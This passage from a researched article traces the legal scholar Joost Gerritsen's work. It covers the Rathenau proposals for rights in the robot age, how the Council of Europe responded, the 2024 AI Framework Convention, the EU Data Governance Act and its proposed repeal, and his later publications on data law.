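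The authors modelled their proposed convention on the Oviedo Convention. PACE had asked for a treaty on bioethics in 1991, and the Council of Europe had one by 1997. It requires informed consent to medical interventions, and its Article 2 puts the interests of the human being above "the sole interest of society or science". Society's interests can prevail only in precisely defined situations and under strict conditions. The authors called this a "default setting" in favour of the individual, and wanted the same for digital technology. They thought privacy was being lost gradually through a long series of small debates, which should do less damage if the individual's interests prevail unless someone shows a strong reason to override them.

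The analogy has limits. A patient consents to one operation proposed by a doctor in the room, whereas someone walking through a city passes hundreds of devices run by companies they have never heard of, and the authors doubted that consent would work there. The Oviedo Convention has also had only modest success as a treaty. The United Kingdom and Germany never signed it, the Netherlands signed but did not ratify it, and individuals cannot bring complaints under it to the Strasbourg court. A similar convention for robots could have left many Europeans without protection, even if its principles were right.

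### Recommendation 2102 and the replies to it

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) reported that on 28 April 2017 it adopted a recommendation based on Le Déaut's own report. The Rathenau Instituut's Dutch summary wrongly states that PACE adopted "Human rights in the robot age" that day.

The Rathenau study clearly influenced that text. Le Déaut gave the two rights their own chapter in his report, much of it in nearly the same words as the study. But he changed the second right into a right to choose between human contact and a robot. This solves the My Spoon problem, because someone who would rather eat alone with a machine can do so. The new wording also omits "meaningful", so it sets no standard for the quality of the contact.

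The Assembly's legal committee backed most of the draft. Its rapporteur, Boriss Cilevičs, thought a complete loss of human contact might even engage Article 3 of the ECHR, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. He admitted that there was very little legal expertise on these questions. His committee also proposed the paragraph that quotes Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention.

In paragraph 9.4 of Recommendation 2102, the Assembly proposed guidelines on the "recognition of new rights". The first is the right to refuse profiling, location tracking, and manipulation or influence by a "coach". This wording is more precise than the report's "measured" and "analysed", but keeps its reference to coaching. The second is the right to choose a human being over a robot, but only in care and assistance for elderly people and people with disabilities. Van Est and Gerritsen had also mentioned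 children, and thought the right might matter outside care too.

The Assembly did not ask for a new convention, which was the report's main recommendation, but it kept the report's two rights in a narrower form. Le Déaut had written only that some of Oviedo's principles "could be extended" beyond biomedicine. It is also odd to recognise a human right in guidelines, which are not binding.

Two of the Council of Europe's expert committees commented in June 2017. In *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)* (2017), the steering committee for human rights offered to consider the Assembly's concerns during a review of older people's rights the following year. In *CDMSI comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102 (2017)* (2017), the committee on media and the information society listed existing texts and work in progress, including a draft report on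 algorithms and human rights. Since that work was already under way, the Council's later recommendation on algorithms cannot simply be attributed to the Rathenau study.

The Committee of Ministers replied in October 2017. It agreed with the "general thrust" of the recommendation but endorsed neither right. On profiling and tracking, it pointed mainly to the work, begun years earlier, to modernise Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty. It passed the question of elderly care to the steering committee, much as that committee had suggested. In February 2019 the ministers issued a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms, warning that personalised persuasion can affect people's ability to form opinions and make independent decisions. The warning is close to the report's concern about coaching, but no source shows that it came from the report.

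### The 2024 Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe eventually wrote a treaty. In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up a committee to study a legal framework for AI. PACE asked for a binding instrument in October 2020 because it thought companies' voluntary principles were not enough, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Parliamentary Assembly calls for legally binding instrument*. The Council of Europe (2024) published a final draft of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, and the ministers adopted the treaty in May.

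The treaty contains neither of the proposed rights. States must take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy and to protect privacy wherever AI systems are involved. They must also seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with a machine, but this doesn't entitle anyone to deal with a human instead. A 2020 feasibility study had gone further and suggested reserving for humans the tasks that would risk violating human dignity if machines did them, but the final text has no such rule.

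It also differs from the treaty Van Est and Gerritsen had in mind. It covers AI systems, but not the internet, robotics or virtual reality as such. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state may choose how to address the risks from other companies. Most of the report's examples, from Facebook to Runkeeper, involve these other companies. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, one of the two interests that Van Est and Gerritsen said usually outweigh privacy.

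The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. It takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A search found no record of whether it had taken effect by late 2026.

Van Est and Gerritsen called for a treaty in this field two years before official work on one began. The official convention resembles the one they proposed, but no source connects their proposal with the drafting, and by 2019 many others were calling for rules on AI. Their two rights had a documented influence on paragraph 9.4, through Le Déaut, and very probably influenced the EU ethics group.

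## His later writing on data law and new technologies

Since the 2017 report, Gerritsen has written mostly about who may collect and share data and what others may do with it afterwards. Utrecht University lists a selection of fourteen works by him from 2018 to 2024.

| Year | Work | Publisher or journal |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A fair gig economy | Beleid en Maatschappij |
| 2020 | Better protected against biometry | Beleid en Maatschappij |
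| 2020 | Data solidarity for health | Rathenau Instituut |
| 2020 | Valued at work (digital monitoring of employees) | Rathenau Instituut |
| 2020 | Feet on the ground (data-driven innovation in cities) | Rathenau Instituut |
| 2021 | Article on the VoetbalTV case | European Data Protection Law Review |
| 2021 | Article on the Debat Direct app case | Computerrecht |
| 2021 | Tackling deepfakes in European policy | European Parliamentary Research Service |
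| 2021 | Tactful non-contact research (a GDPR guide for researchers) | Utrecht University |
| 2022 | Society and synthetic cells | Rathenau Instituut |
| 2023 | The Data Governance Act (DGA): Modern, yet irrelevant? | NtER |
| 2023 | Tech scan: immersive technologies | Rathenau Instituut |
| 2023 | Tech scan: generative AI | Rathenau Instituut |
| 2024 | Commentary on Article 40 of the Law Enforcement Directive | Oxford University Press |

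The list names no co-authors and doesn't show what Gerritsen contributed. Six of the fourteen works come from the Rathenau Instituut, so their conclusions are the institute's and not necessarily his. The article on the Data Governance Act is the only work that another source credits to him alone.

### The Data Governance Act

That article appeared in NtER, a Dutch journal of European law. Its Dutch title asks whether the act is modern or irrelevant, while the English title on the university's list suggests it could be both.

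The Data Governance Act (DGA) is an EU regulation that has applied since September 2023. An older law, the Open Data Directive, already required public bodies to let people re-use much of their ordinary information. The DGA deals with data that these bodies hold but can't simply publish, because it contains personal details, business secrets, confidential statistics or other people's intellectual property. It also regulates "data intermediation services", such as data marketplaces, and "data altruism" organisations, which collect data that people donate for the public good. A German app, for instance, used readings from donors' smartwatches to find COVID-19 hotspots.

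Wheeler and Gerritsen (2025), in *Data Governance Act (DGA)*, explain how re-use works and why it may achieve little. They wrote the article for the bulletin of ECTA, a European association of trade mark lawyers. Because they wrote it together, it is only a rough guide to Gerritsen's own views.

Suppose a company wants a city's records of insulation subsidies so that it can tell builders where to look for customers. The DGA does not oblige the city to share them. If the city agrees, it may charge a fee and set conditions. It should anonymise personal data and remove confidential details where possible. The company must report any breach that lets someone identify the residents again.

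Wheeler and Gerritsen's main complaint about this part of the act was that companies wouldn't know what to expect from public bodies unless governments adopted a clear policy on re-use. They thought the act would mostly create work for governments, which have to find out what data they hold and end exclusive contracts in time. They also doubted that the definition of a data intermediation service was clear enough. The act's preamble describes at length what the definition excludes, which they thought raised more questions than it answered. By then, only a handful of intermediaries and one data altruism organisation, from Spain, had registered.

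The low number of intermediaries was weak evidence at the time, because existing ones had until 24 September 2025 to comply. Wheeler and Gerritsen left open whether the number would grow. The title of the 2023 article is more critical than anything in the 2025 one, which never calls the act irrelevant. Wheeler and Gerritsen's strongest criticism is perhaps of the rules on sending non-personal data outside the EU, where they found the DGA less strict than the GDPR and suggested economic motives as the reason.

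The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, also had trouble seeing what the DGA would change for the Netherlands because the act was so abstract and technical, according to Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het voorstel van wet tot uitvoering van* (2023). It asked the government for concrete examples and a better explanation of how the act fits with the GDPR. The minister replied that few organisations fell under the act so far because its purpose was to encourage new ones, and that how the two laws work together would have to become clear in practice. The first answer is fair for a market that barely exists, but it makes it hard to say when the act has failed.

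In a footnote, the Council of State refers readers to Gerritsen's 2023 article for an extensive discussion of the kinds of data sharing the act covers. The footnote shows that the government's legal advisers knew his work, but not that their criticisms came from him.

The best evidence that the act is irrelevant, at least to Dutch companies, came later. PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA* (2025) reports that the government told members of parliament that no Dutch law allows commercial re-use of protected public data and that it did not plan one. Existing laws allow re-use only for historical, statistical, scientific or journalistic research. A university might therefore be able to study the insulation subsidies, but the company in the example would get no data. Even a new law might not help the company much, because the GDPR restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original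 one.

The Netherlands must still run a central information point for such data. The European Commission estimated that this would cost a member state 10.6 million euros, plus 600,000 euros a year, though the Dutch government expected to pay less. The PONT article calls the act a "paper tiger", but it cites Gerritsen only on the duty to warn a company when someone misuses its non-personal data. It also suggests that commercial re-use may be undesirable because more people would be identified from the data, which would make the act's failure in the Netherlands partly a good thing.

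### The plan to repeal the act

On 19 November 2025, eight weeks after the deadline for existing intermediaries, the European Commission proposed repealing the DGA. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is the main part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission estimates that the changes would save businesses up to 5 billion euros by 2029.

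Most of the DGA's rules would move into the Data Act, the EU's law on data from connected products. Registration would become voluntary for data intermediaries, according to MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus*. The rules on protected and ordinary public data would be combined, and public bodies would have to allow re-use of both. That reading relies on the draft leaving out the clause that makes re-use optional. If it is right, the proposal would remove the weakness that matters most to the company in the example, though the GDPR would still apply to the residents' data.

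MediaLaws also objects that the draft gives public bodies no practical guidance on opening protected data. It adds that registration was never the main obstacle for intermediaries, which lacked support from governments and the Commission. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, argues that merging laws with different aims creates ambiguity and makes them harder to enforce. Both criticisms suggest that the proposal would leave much of the uncertainty Wheeler and Gerritsen described.

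The repeal is not yet law. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament must settle its own position before the two sides can negotiate, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, which may slow the process. A search found no later step, so the DGA presumably still applies.

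The Commission wanted information to stop counting as personal data for any organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. This could have made re-use easier, since a company that received coded records without the key might have fallen outside the GDPR altogether. White reports that the governments have already rejected the change and want to keep the existing definition.

### The Rathenau scans

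In 2023 the Rathenau Instituut launched the Rathenau Scans, a series of short overviews of emerging technologies. Outside evaluators had told the institute to be less modest and take clearer positions in public debate, according to the Rathenau Instituut (2024). The first three scans covered quantum technology, immersive technology and generative AI.

The last two are on Gerritsen's publication list. No source specifies his part in either. He probably worked on the legal passages, since law is his field, but this is a guess.

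The Rathenau Instituut published the 69-page *Immersieve technologieën* in October 2023. Its topics include virtual and augmented reality, which Van Est and Gerritsen had covered in 2017.

The other scan is about systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The Rathenau Instituut's *Rathenau Scan* (2024) covers what the technology can do, what it may do later, which public values it puts at risk and what policymakers can do. It starts from a dispute among experts. Some thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, while others thought this was exaggerated or worried more about prejudice and wrong answers.

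The Rathenau Instituut's *Scan Generatieve AI* (Dutch original, 2023) asks who profits from generative AI and who bears the burden, including creative workers and the environment. It warns that a few technology companies are gaining so much power that societies may lose democratic control of digital technology. It also asks what it means to be human in a world of robots, a question close to the concern behind the 2017 proposal for a right to meaningful human contact.

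In *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, the Rathenau Instituut concluded that generative AI worsens known risks such as discrimination and adds new ones, for instance to intellectual property and human development. The institute told organisations and citizens to ask whether they could use the technology responsibly at all, and called on governments to review and strengthen their policies.

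The Rathenau Instituut's *Scan Generative AI* (English edition, 2024) points out that the EU's AI Act, still forthcoming at the time, relies on open norms about respect for human rights. Nobody could yet tell when a developer had reduced the risk of discrimination to an acceptable level, or who would decide what was acceptable. A company that tested its hiring software and found a small gap between men and women would not know whether it had done enough.

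Later events have supported this worry. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. Rijo reports that the Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the availability of technical standards. Such standards are meant to turn open norms into something a company can check. The delay gives regulators more time to answer the institute's question, but job applicants will wait longer for protection.

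### Biometrics, deepfakes and synthetic cells

Utrecht University describes facial recognition and deepfakes as typical subjects for Gerritsen. "Better protected against biometry" (2020) is about technology that recognises people by physical features such as faces or fingerprints. "Tackling deepfakes in European policy" (2021), a study for the European Parliament's research service, is about realistic fake images, video and sound.

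EU law on deepfakes has become stricter since then. A ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. By the same date, according to Rijo, providers of generative systems already on the market had to start marking their output. The trend is less clear for biometrics, because the governments' position on the Digital Omnibus would allow the use of sensitive data to verify identity, with new safeguards. No source connects either development with Gerritsen's work.

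"Society and synthetic cells" (2022) is a position paper that sets out the views of the Future Panel on Synthetic Life. Synthetic cells, which scientists are trying to build from lifeless parts, are a clear example of what the 2017 report called "biology becoming technology".

### Police data and court cases

Gerritsen's 2024 commentary on Article 40 appears in an Oxford University Press book that explains the EU's Law Enforcement Directive. The directive governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, which the GDPR mostly does not cover. Article 40 requires the Commission and the member states to work with countries outside the EU on enforcing data protection, for instance by passing on complaints and helping with investigations. Other articles set the conditions for police to send personal data abroad, and Article 40 does not itself allow such transfers.

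Two of his 2021 articles deal with Dutch disputes involving Debat Direct, an app for following debates in the Dutch parliament, and VoetbalTV, a company that filmed amateur football matches and showed them online. The Dutch data protection authority fined VoetbalTV 575,000 euros because it thought a purely commercial interest could never justify using people's data without consent. A court annulled the fine in 2020. In 2024, in a case about the Dutch tennis association, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that a commercial interest can be enough if it is lawful, the use of the data is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

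Gerritsen also appears on PrivacyPod, a data protection podcast, to discuss the Court's rulings. The notes by PrivacyPod (2022) announce his return and a plan for a regular section. They link to a list of pending cases on his website GDPRBeetle, which looks like a forerunner of the Digibeetle newsletter. By September 2023 the section was called "Joost Case Corner", and PrivacyPod (2023) advertised an extra-long episode on three judgments and five pending cases. In one judgment, a bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but usually not their names. The notes list the cases but don't include Gerritsen's opinion of them.

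The DGA article with Wheeler is his most recent publication that a search found. The search found no article, interview or talk by him from 2025 or 2026 on the AI Act or on lawyers' use of AI, which is a little surprising because he co-founded an association of AI lawyers. He may well have covered both subjects in Digibeetle's newsletter or in his teaching.
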